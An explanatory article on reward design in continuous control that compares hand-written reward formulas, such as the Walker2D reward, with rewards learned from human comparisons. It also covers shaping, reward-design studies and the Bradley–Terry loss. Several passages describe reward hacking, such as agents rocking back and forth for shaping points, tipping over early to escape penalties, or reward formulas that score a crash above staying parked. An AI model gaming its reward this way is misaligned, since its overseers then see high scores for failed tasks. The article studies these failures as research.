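# Hand-designed rewards and rewards learned from human preferences in continuous control

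## What is a reward function, and where does it come from in continuous control?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number computed by a rule called the reward function. In continuous control, which deals mostly with robots and other moving bodies, the agent's actions are real numbers such as joint torques, and it must choose new ones many times a second. An engineer can write the reward function by hand as a formula or a short program, which gives a hand-designed reward. Alternatively, people can watch pairs of short clips and say which behaviour they prefer, and a model, usually a neural network, can learn from their answers to compute a learned reward.

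### A walker and its score

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes a widely used test environment in which an agent controls a simulated two-legged robot. The robot has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each moment, 17 numbers describe its *state*: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six hinges, the speeds at which all of these change, and the forward speed. The agent responds with an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. The simulator then computes the robot's motion over the next 0.008 seconds, which is one *time step*, so the agent acts 125 times per simulated second. An *episode* is one attempt at walking. It lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and by default it ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8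 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting that network.

After every step the environment computes one number:

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, the speed is in metres per second, and the last term is a charge for effort. A walker that moves at 1.5 metres per second with every torque at half strength earns 1 + 1.5 − 0.0015, or just under 2.5. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Most algorithms discount later rewards, with a factor γ slightly below 1:

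return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds of walking) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reward 500 steps ahead (4 seconds) counts for less than 1%, so a fall that far away hardly affects what the agent does now.

In the undiscounted return, each metre of progress adds 125 points at any pace, because a step lasts 0.008 seconds. Standing still for a whole episode brings 1,000 points, as much as eight metres of progress would add. Applying full torque at all six hinges throughout the episode subtracts only 6 points, the equivalent of about five centimetres, so the effort term has little effect on the return. Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D*, a variant of the environment, keeps speed and effort as two separate numbers, and its users recover the usual trade-off by weighting them 1 and 0.001. A person chose those weights, and they don't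 follow from anything about walking.

Hand-designed and learned rewards both rely on the assumption, known as the "reward hypothesis", that a single number per step can express any goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

### The test environments

The walker belongs to a small family of simulated tasks from which most of the evidence on rewards comes.

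- MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is the physics engine that moves the walker, and Gym (now Gymnasium) is the library that packages it and similar robots as ready-made tasks.
- *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) uses the same engine for a larger set of bodies and puts every task on one scale, with scores from 0 to 1,000, which makes results easier to compare than Gym's, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) explains.
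- *Meta-World* (2019) contains 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and its revision, *Meta-World+* (2025), grades agents by their average success rate.

Researchers still use the Control Suite. *V-Simba* (2026) tests its method on 18 of the suite's tasks, and *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses 20 that other developers rebuilt to run on graphics processors. Each environment has its own hand-designed reward, called the *benchmark reward*. Experimenters often treat it as the ground truth when they evaluate a method, even though it is a formula that someone wrote.

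### Why movement is hard to score

A chess program can learn from wins and losses, and most video games keep a score. For walking, distance covered can serve as a reward, but it is only part of what people want from a walk. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), though otherwise sceptical of numerical rewards, gives distance as an example of a number that the task generates naturally. The formula above gives the same reward to a walker that strides, one that hops with both feet together and one that drags a leg, provided that they stay upright and match in speed and torque. More joints allow more such alternatives. According to *V-Simba*, the simplest task in the Control Suite uses three numbers for the state and one for the action, and the most complex uses 223 and 38.

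A designer adds terms to the reward to rule out unwanted movements, and each term needs a weight. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the right trade-off is often unknown, so the designer has to try several settings and see what policy each one produces. Small changes in the reward can produce very different behaviour. Some outcomes also have no sensible numerical value. An event that must never happen calls for an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle one, so designers use a finite penalty instead. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a cancer treatment study that assigned the patient's death a value of −60.

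A reward function also has to be computed from what the sensors or the simulator report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, gives the example of scrambling an egg. Most people know a good scrambled egg when they see one, but it is unclear what function of a robot's sensor readings would identify it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, adds that social norms are hard to put into an engineered reward. Short formulas can also contain plain mistakes. According to the Farama Foundation's version notes, the walker in earlier releases received the bonus for staying upright even on steps when it was no longer upright.

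### Sparse and dense rewards

Any reward is a stand-in for the *intended task*, which is what the designer or user wants done, such as crossing a room on two legs at an even pace.

The simplest reward is a *sparse* success signal, for example 1 when the walker passes a line five metres away and 0 at all other times. It includes few of the designer's guesses about how to walk, so a somersault over the line would also count. But an untrained agent learns almost nothing from it. Random torques make the walker fall long before the line, so episode after episode returns 0 and no policy looks better than any other. Lee and colleagues left sparse rewards out of their benchmark partly because of this exploration problem.

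A *dense* reward, such as the walker's formula, gives a graded number at every step, so a walker that lurches forward ten centimetres scores higher than one that collapses on the spot. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. With shaping, however, the designer specifies something of how to do the task as well as what the task is, and an agent may collect the intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces could learn to capture them but still lose games.

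Each Meta-World task has a fixed success criterion for grading and a shaped reward for training, and the shaped reward has to be maintained. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) rebuilt the 50 tasks around a different robot arm and tuned each reward function to make sure an agent could solve the task.

### Writing a rule, or recognising a better walk

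In their poster *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag list three ways a person can tell a robot what to do: define a reward function, supply example movements to imitate, or compare two movements that the robot proposes. They call comparison the least demanding, because the person has to provide only a few bits of information. Examples are hard to produce for a body like the walker's, since no one can set six torques by hand 125 times a second. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli point out more generally, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, that an expert may recognise a behaviour, or something close to it, without being able to demonstrate it.

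Someone writing a reward formula has to know which quantities matter, find them in the state and weigh them against each other, while someone comparing two clips only needs an opinion about them. In the experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors judged the walker using a few lines of instructions, which defined the robot's centre as the joint where its three limbs meet. They were to choose the clip in which that joint moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the clip in which it was higher. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

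These instructions list much the same criteria as the formula, with progress first and height second, but they give no weights. They omit effort because a viewer cannot see torque, and the researchers removed the torque penalty from the benchmark reward for the same reason. With comparisons, nobody has to write a formula, but someone still has to know what to look for. Here the experimenters decided what good walking was and described it to the contractors in English instead of code.

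Using a learned reward instead of a formula changes little for the agent. A learned reward can estimate the value of movements that nobody has judged, as *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes, so it can serve as a dense reward, and a standard algorithm can use it in place of the formula. However, *PAWS* (2026), which presents a preference-learning method for simulated robots, warns that such methods can inherit the biases of the people who judge the movements.

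The choice of learning algorithm matters more with a learned reward than with a fixed formula. *On-policy* algorithms, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn from steps that the current policy has just taken and then discard them. They tolerate a reward that changes during training, as a learned reward usually does, but they need a lot of practice. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keep old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. They need less practice, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so the program has to score the old steps again.

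### From ranked demonstrations to neural reward models

Learning from comparisons predates its use with deep networks. One early motive was swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour is specified for the whole swarm, so an expert finds it hard to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) instead had the robot demonstrate a policy and the expert rank it against earlier ones. Their program used the rankings to estimate how good any policy was, built a new candidate from that estimate, and repeated the cycle.

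A year later the same three researchers set out to reduce the number of rankings. The method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, describes a run by the fractions of time u₁, u₂, … that the robot spends in each of a set of sensorimotor states, and scores it with a weighted sum:

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The algorithm searches for weights that rank each preferred run above its rival by a margin. It then chooses the next policy to show by estimating how useful the expert's verdict on it would be. It was tested on two small problems, getting a car up a hill and setting the dose of one drug in a model of cancer treatment. On both, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. The rankings came from a program rather than a human, and it favoured whichever run reached the hilltop soonest or left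 the patient with the least tumour and toxicity. Such a program is called a *synthetic teacher*, and much of the later evidence also depends on one.

Other groups learned different things from the answers. Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, showed their expert (also automated) pairs of short runs from the same starting state, only ten steps long in most tests, and inferred the expert's target policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues learned to rank the actions available in each state, within a framework that allows two runs to be incomparable. Wirth and colleagues classify methods by whether they learn a policy, a model of the preferences or a numerical utility. Today's learned rewards developed from the utility approach. By 2014, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues had reduced the procedure to a loop of showing a pair, recording the preference, updating the utility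 and searching for the next solution.

These methods were limited to small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* says that the continuous tasks of Akrour's group had four degrees of freedom and that their rewards were linear in hand-coded features. "Hand-coded" is not quite accurate for *APRIL*, where a clustering algorithm built the features from the robot's own sensor data, but the reward was still a weighted sum of a few features. In 2017, a neural network replaced the weighted sum, and clips of one or two seconds replaced whole runs. Human contractors could then train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, including the walker.

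A comparison of hand-designed and learned rewards has to consider effort, data, exploitation and behaviour. Effort is the human time and skill needed to write and revise a formula or to watch clips. Data covers both the number of human comparisons (feedback efficiency) and the number of environment steps (sample efficiency) needed to reach a given performance. Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when the agent scores highly on the reward but fails the intended task. Behaviour is how the trained agent moves, and whether it moves the way people wanted.

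## How is a reward designed by hand, and how much work does it take?

The walker's reward has only three terms, for speed, survival and effort, but their weights can determine whether the robot learns to walk.

### How three weights decide what the walker does

Leave out the effort term at first. A walker that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000 points. One that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 200 steps earns 4 points a step, or 800, so the formula ranks standing above running. A steady walk at 1 metre per second beats both. The returns change with the size of the survival bonus:

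| Behaviour | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Run at 3 m/s, fall after 200 steps | 600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Walk at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Walking earns the most in every column, but the agent has to learn to walk, and it falls many times along the way. Suppose a half-trained walker manages 800 steps at 1 metre per second before it falls. With a bonus of 1 it earns 1,600, more than the 1,000 for standing still. With a bonus of 5 it earns 4,800, less than the 5,000 for standing still, so trying to walk lowers its return and it learns to stay put. With no bonus, an agent that falls loses only the distance it might still have covered. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and found that it fell forward when the bonus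 was too small and stood still when it was too large.

The right size for the survival bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained the standard MuJoCo robots by changing the policy's parameters at random and moving towards the changes that raised the return. With the bonus in place, the robots stood still for a thousand steps, so Mania and his colleagues subtracted it from the reward during training.

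Designers include a bonus for every step the agent survives because penalties alone can encourage it to end the episode early. If the agent loses points at every step and a fall ends the episode, it can lose fewer points by falling at once. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates this with a pendulum whose episode ends when it leans too far. When the pendulum received only penalties, one locally best strategy was to tip over the limit and avoid further penalties. The bonus removes this incentive, and a penalty on the last step can too.

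Changing the effort weight from its default of 0.001 can have as large an effect. At a weight of 1, a walker moving at 1.5 metres per second with every torque at half strength loses 1.5 points per step for effort. This cancels its reward for speed, so it would score just as well standing still with its motors almost idle.

The discount factor, γ, also affects which behavior scores higher, although it doesn't appear in the formula. The totals of 1,000 for standing still and 800 for the run that ends in a fall count every step equally. With γ at 0.99, standing still is worth about 100 and the run about 346, so the run scores higher. Standing still scores higher only when γ exceeds roughly 0.9994. Two engineers who use the same formula with different discount factors are therefore giving their agents different tasks.

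### The terms in current robot controllers

Robots outside the benchmarks usually have to follow commands, such as a speed and a turning rate from a joystick. The main reward term then measures how closely the robot complies. In *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains one controller for 50 different legged robots, the term for horizontal velocity is

2 × exp(−error² / 0.25)

where the error is the gap between commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A perfect match earns 2 points, a gap of 0.25 earns about 1.56 and a gap of 0.5 about 0.74. The walker's speed term grows without limit, but this one has a ceiling, so the robot gains nothing by going faster than the command.

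Further terms discourage hopping, shuffling and shaking. The reward in *CARO* (2026), a controller for a four-legged robot, has at least 14 terms. One penalises any departure from a body height of 36 centimetres. Another, applied when a foot lands, rewards time in the air beyond half a second and penalises anything shorter, which discourages shuffling. Others penalise slipping feet, collisions, abrupt changes of action and joints near their limits. The weights run from 10 for joint limits down to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration, a ratio of 40 million. Much of that spread comes from units, because squared accelerations are very large numbers, so a designer can't judge a term's importance from its weight.

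*HORIZON* (2026), another controller for legged robots, also has at least 14 terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses eight for three four-legged Unitree robots. According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. Their own reward has fewer than ten, because they add a term only when they find they need it. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has only eight, five of which measure how closely the robot copies a reference motion. The reference motion supplies the style of movement that other designers have to describe in formulas, so part of the work shifts from writing terms to collecting motions.

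| Controller | Robots | Reward terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | two humanoids | fewer than 10 |
| *Bridging the Gap* | three Unitree quadrupeds | 8 |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | humanoids copying motions | 8 |
| *HORIZON* | legged robots | at least 14 |
| *CARO* | a quadruped | at least 14 |
| *Shape Your Body* | 50 legged robots | 23 |

*CARO*, *HORIZON*, *Shape Your Body* and the quadruped version of *Bridging the Gap* all give vertical bouncing a weight of 2 and rolling or pitching a weight of 0.05. This exact match suggests that designers copy some weights from one another and adjust the rest, rather than tuning every entry in a long table from scratch.

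However, weights don't always carry over to a new body. For its quadrupeds, *Bridging the Gap* weights forward and sideways velocity at 1.5 and turning at 0.75. For the humanoid G1, it weights velocity at 1 and turning at 2, and a separate term with a weight of −200 applies when the episode ends in failure. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one model on several quadrupeds but keeps the different weights that earlier developers had optimised for each robot. *Shape Your Body* shows that a designer can avoid some of this tuning for each robot. It averages joint and foot terms over the number of joints and feet a robot has, adjusts other quantities for size and mass, and uses one set of 23 weights for all 50 bodies.

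Many designers also change the weights during training. An untrained robot incurs every penalty at once, and heavy penalties would teach it to do as little as possible. Seo and colleagues therefore start with light penalties and raise them as the robot learns to stay upright longer. *Shape Your Body* does something similar and also sets the sum of most terms to zero whenever it would be negative. No step then lowers the robot's total reward, so it can't gain by falling early. But each of these methods adds more settings, such as how fast the penalties should rise.

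### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some of these terms are shaping rewards, or hints about how to do the task. For example, if the goal is to cross a line five metres away, the designer might add a point for every ten centimetres of forward movement. If the robot loses no points for moving backwards, it can collect points forever by rocking back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, for example the distance covered so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

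F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it goes back. The discounted extra rewards over an episode of T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still the best.

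Without discounting, a walker whose potential is its distance in metres has collected 3 points of shaping reward by the three-metre mark. If it falls there, the potential drops to zero and the shaping reward for the last step is −3. The shaping reward helps the agent along the way by rewarding steps forward and penalising steps back, but it adds up to zero over the failed run.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that if a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, any added reward that is not potential-based may change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

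Most terms in the controllers above lack the guarantee. The total survival bonus depends on how long the robot stays up, and the total torque penalty depends on every action it takes, so neither cancels over an episode. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reproduces the code for a standard humanoid task, which includes both kinds of term. The progress term is based on a potential before and after each step, much as Ng and colleagues require. The other terms include a bonus for an upright torso, given only above a threshold of 0.93, and a penalty for any joint beyond 98% of its range.

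Designers often want a reward term to change the best policy, so they don't want the theorem's guarantee that it won't. A penalty on jerky actions, for instance, is meant to make a smooth gait score better than a jerky one. The theorem matters for terms that are only meant to help the agent learn. For example, a reward for time in the air may be added to encourage the agent to lift its feet, but end up determining the rhythm of the gait.

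The theorem also concerns only the best possible policy, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot, varying their weights from a tenth of the normal value to ten times it. Potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but training succeeded over a much wider range of weights, so their practical benefit is mainly that they need less tuning. At higher weights, ordinary shaping terms led the robot to satisfy them at the expense of the main task, and a reward for a fixed upright posture harmed performance most.

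### The trial-and-error loop

Without such a guarantee, the designer trains an agent, watches it move, guesses which term caused whatever looks wrong, changes a weight or adds a term, and trains again. Each round used to take hours of computing. Seo and colleagues can now train a humanoid to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and they keep the reward short partly because that makes tuning faster. Faster hardware doesn't reduce the time a person spends watching the agent and working out what went wrong.

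In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers designed rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the authors. Eight of the ten teams described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully specified its problem by giving the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. If any of these is missing, a reader may not know which behaviour the reward favours, as the walker's reversal at γ = 0.99 shows.

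At least 13 of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. None of the eight closely studied publications with such hints separated them from the actual goal or discussed whether they were safe. A penalty for changing lanes will sometimes discourage a driver from moving away from a pedestrian.

Knox and colleagues then compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

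To measure how much risk a reward tolerates, they looked for the point at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −10 for crashing. Driving then scores as well on average as staying parked when the chance of arriving safely is only 1/11, or ten crashes for every safe arrival. To make driving worthwhile only below one crash per million trips, the penalty would have to be about 100 million. When the break-even crash rates of the nine published rewards are converted into kilometres per collision, none required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was written for a racing game. Under the strictest of them, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver before staying parked scored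 better.

A designer might defend the mild penalties because a beginner penalized 100 million for each crash will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers of legged robots do much the same when they increase penalties during training. In Knox and colleagues' approach, however, the final weight should reflect what people want, whereas designers who use trial and error stop at whatever weight produces an acceptable agent.

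Trial and error also fits the reward to the algorithm used during tuning, because the designer keeps the weights that happened to work with one algorithm, one discount factor and one length of training. A second algorithm tested on the same reward starts at a disadvantage. Knox and colleagues object less when a designer tunes only a separate shaping term, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task should be.

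### What experts do with four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues tested these suspicions in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a problem small enough to check. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

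Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, using a simple algorithm that keeps its estimates in a table. With a discount factor of 0.8, one reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training. With a factor of 0.99, the same reward led to about 13,000. They then ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two orders agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between those two discount factors was 0.07, so a reward's success with one barely predicted its success with the other. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons on a smaller set of 107 rewards.

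They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour each to design a reward and choose an algorithm. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. 53% of them submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because for at least some positions of food and water, the best policy under that reward wasn't the best policy for avoiding hunger. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The often-quoted figure of 68% for overfitting refers to these 22 participants, not all 30.

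Most of the failures came from rewarding each situation according to how good it was, without considering how rewards add up over time. Participants' comments showed that 83% of them chose rewards this way, while only about 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant gave the worst score to being both hungry and thirsty, the best to being neither, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. A survival bonus of 5 can lead to the same problem. Staying upright earns points because it is good, but the points add up until standing still scores almost as well as walking.

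The grid has a handful of squares and the walker has a continuous state, so applying these results to robots is an inference. Designing a reward for a robot should be harder in one respect, because the designer may have to set 14 or 23 weights and can't compute the best policy to check them. But a robotics team has far longer than an hour, can copy weights that worked before and can see a bad gait on video. Most of Booth and colleagues' experts were also students, including seven advanced undergraduates. The percentages probably don't carry over to robots. The confusion between rating a moment and rating a sum looks the most likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on the size of the problem.

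People without any training may also do better than these results suggest. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked non-experts to direct an agent in small, predictable tasks, either by stating a goal or by assigning rewards. The goals and rewards were about equally accurate, although the participants strongly preferred to state goals. The tasks involved no noisy physics and did not require balancing speed against torque.

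### Checking the weights before training

The slowest part of the loop is training an agent to find out what a set of weights does. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied a check that needs no training. An expert watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each pair. A program then computes the return of every run under the proposed reward and counts how often the higher return belongs to the run that the expert chose. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarises the result:

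TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the expert rates as equal. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the expert judges ten pairs and the reward agrees on eight and disagrees on two, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the reward agrees on seven, disagrees on two and rates one as equal, the coefficient is 5/√(10 × 9), or about 0.53.

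Because the coefficient compares total returns, it can detect the error that Booth and colleagues found. A reward that looks sensible at each step but gives the wrong total over a run will rank some runs in the wrong order. The check only covers the runs in the collection, so a reward can score 1 and still give a high return to strange behaviour that no recorded run contains.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires the engines of a small spacecraft to land it between two flags. The reward has eight weighted terms, and the default weights differ greatly in size. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tried to find weights that matched an expert's preferences. All could watch 15 pairs of clips and see each run's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

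| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landings on the pad by agents trained on the final weights | 20% | 63% |

The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower on a standard questionnaire. They made nearly as many adjustments as the group without it, so the coefficient helped them find better weights with less frustration more than it reduced the number of attempts.

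With so few people, one person can change a group's average substantially. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was 20 percentage points, as large as its average. This is consistent with one person's weights landing the craft every time and the other four people's never landing it. The difference between the groups passed a one-sided significance test at p = 0.042, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Neither group could train an agent between adjustments, as a designer normally would, so the 20% probably understates what people can achieve when they can. Good weights did exist for these eight terms, since agents trained on the environment's default weights landed on the pad every time.

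The coefficient also shifts some of the work to another person, because it depends on human comparisons. Before the study, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better run in each. Muslimani and colleagues later fit the weights to those comparisons automatically.

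## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

Muslimani and colleagues could fit weights to an expert's comparisons because someone had already chosen the eight reward terms. Usually, a reward is learned without predefined terms. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to map a state and an action directly to a number, and people compare clips of the agent while it is still learning to move.

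### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* introduced the version on which most later methods build. Its program trains a policy and a reward model side by side:

1. The policy controls the robot, and the program records the states and actions without any reward.
2. The program selects pairs of segments from these recordings, each 1.5 seconds long in the robot tasks.
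3. A person watches the two segments as short clips and presses a key: left or right for the better one, up for a tie, down for "can't tell".
4. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts. The changed policy produces new movements, and the cycle repeats.

These steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising with the latest reward model while a person is still deciding. The program stores each answer as two numbers that add up to 1. A preference for the first clip becomes (1, 0) and a tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). The program drops "can't tell" answers.

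The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Viewers spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips, the time to judge grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers used the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held.

A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks came from an untrained policy, whose movements are mostly uncoordinated. After that, the rate of new comparisons gradually fell, reaching half its initial value by two million time steps. The early comparisons give the agent a usable reward to start from. Later ones cover movements that the untrained policy never produced, and without them the agent can maximise a reward model that is inaccurate for its current behaviour.

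### From answers to numbers

Nobody tells the reward model what any single step is worth. It has to find numbers that explain the answers, and for that it needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the sums S₁ and S₂. The chance that a person prefers the first clip is then

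P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

Only the gap between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The sums aren't discounted, which assumes that viewers don't care when in the clip something happens.

The fit is measured by the *cross-entropy loss*, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two stored numbers:

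loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

Suppose the model predicts sums of 2.0 and 1.0. The chance that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73.1%. The loss depends on the answer, and its slope gives the strength with which training changes the gap:

| Person's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First clip better | 0.313 | widens it, with strength 0.269 |
| Tie | 0.813 | narrows it, with strength 0.231 |
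| Second clip better | 1.313 | narrows it, with strength 0.731 |

An answer therefore changes the model more when its predicted chance was low. Over thousands of updates, the network settles on rewards whose predicted chances best fit all the answers.

People also press the wrong key or stop paying attention, even when one clip is obviously better. The plain formula doesn't account for these mistakes. At a gap of 10, it gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one slip adds a loss of 10 and can distort the fit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this lowers the chance from 73.1% to 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 70.8%. The chance of a wrong answer can't fall below 5%, so a slip at a gap of 10 adds a loss of only about 3.

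That allowance may be too small. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite realistic error rates of 5% to 38%, although the estimate comes from work on language models. They also object to the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every clip a single total, which implies that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also tend to prefer A to C, but psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer C to A.

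Rajaram and colleagues' alternative puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, ignoring which clip beat which. It learns a summary of the preferred set and rewards the agent for behaving similarly. When they corrupted up to 20% of the human labels, their agents' returns stayed steady, while those of some rival methods fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets. With 40% corrupted, every method got worse. One drawback is that a mediocre clip counts as preferred if it beat a terrible one.

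A comparison also leaves out how strongly the person felt. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model uses one fixed formula to convert the probability of a preference into a reward gap. If people prefer one clip to another 95% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, whatever the clips show. Hong and colleagues give each pair its own scaling factor, learned during training, so that clear preferences can produce larger gaps and doubtful ones smaller gaps. This led to better policies in their robot tasks. They also report that under the standard loss, the reward model that predicts comparisons most accurately often trains a poor policy, so it is risky to choose between models on accuracy alone.

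### Three predictors and the choice of clips

A network trained on a few hundred answers can easily memorise them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* deals with this by training an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The program rescales each model's output separately, because their scales may differ, and averages the three. It then shifts and scales the average to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the policy trains on it.

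For each model, the program also holds out about 37% (1/e) of the answers, the average share that sampling with replacement leaves out. If the loss on these held-out answers rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the network is memorising, and the program increases a penalty on large network weights. If it falls below 1.1 times the training loss, the program reduces the penalty.

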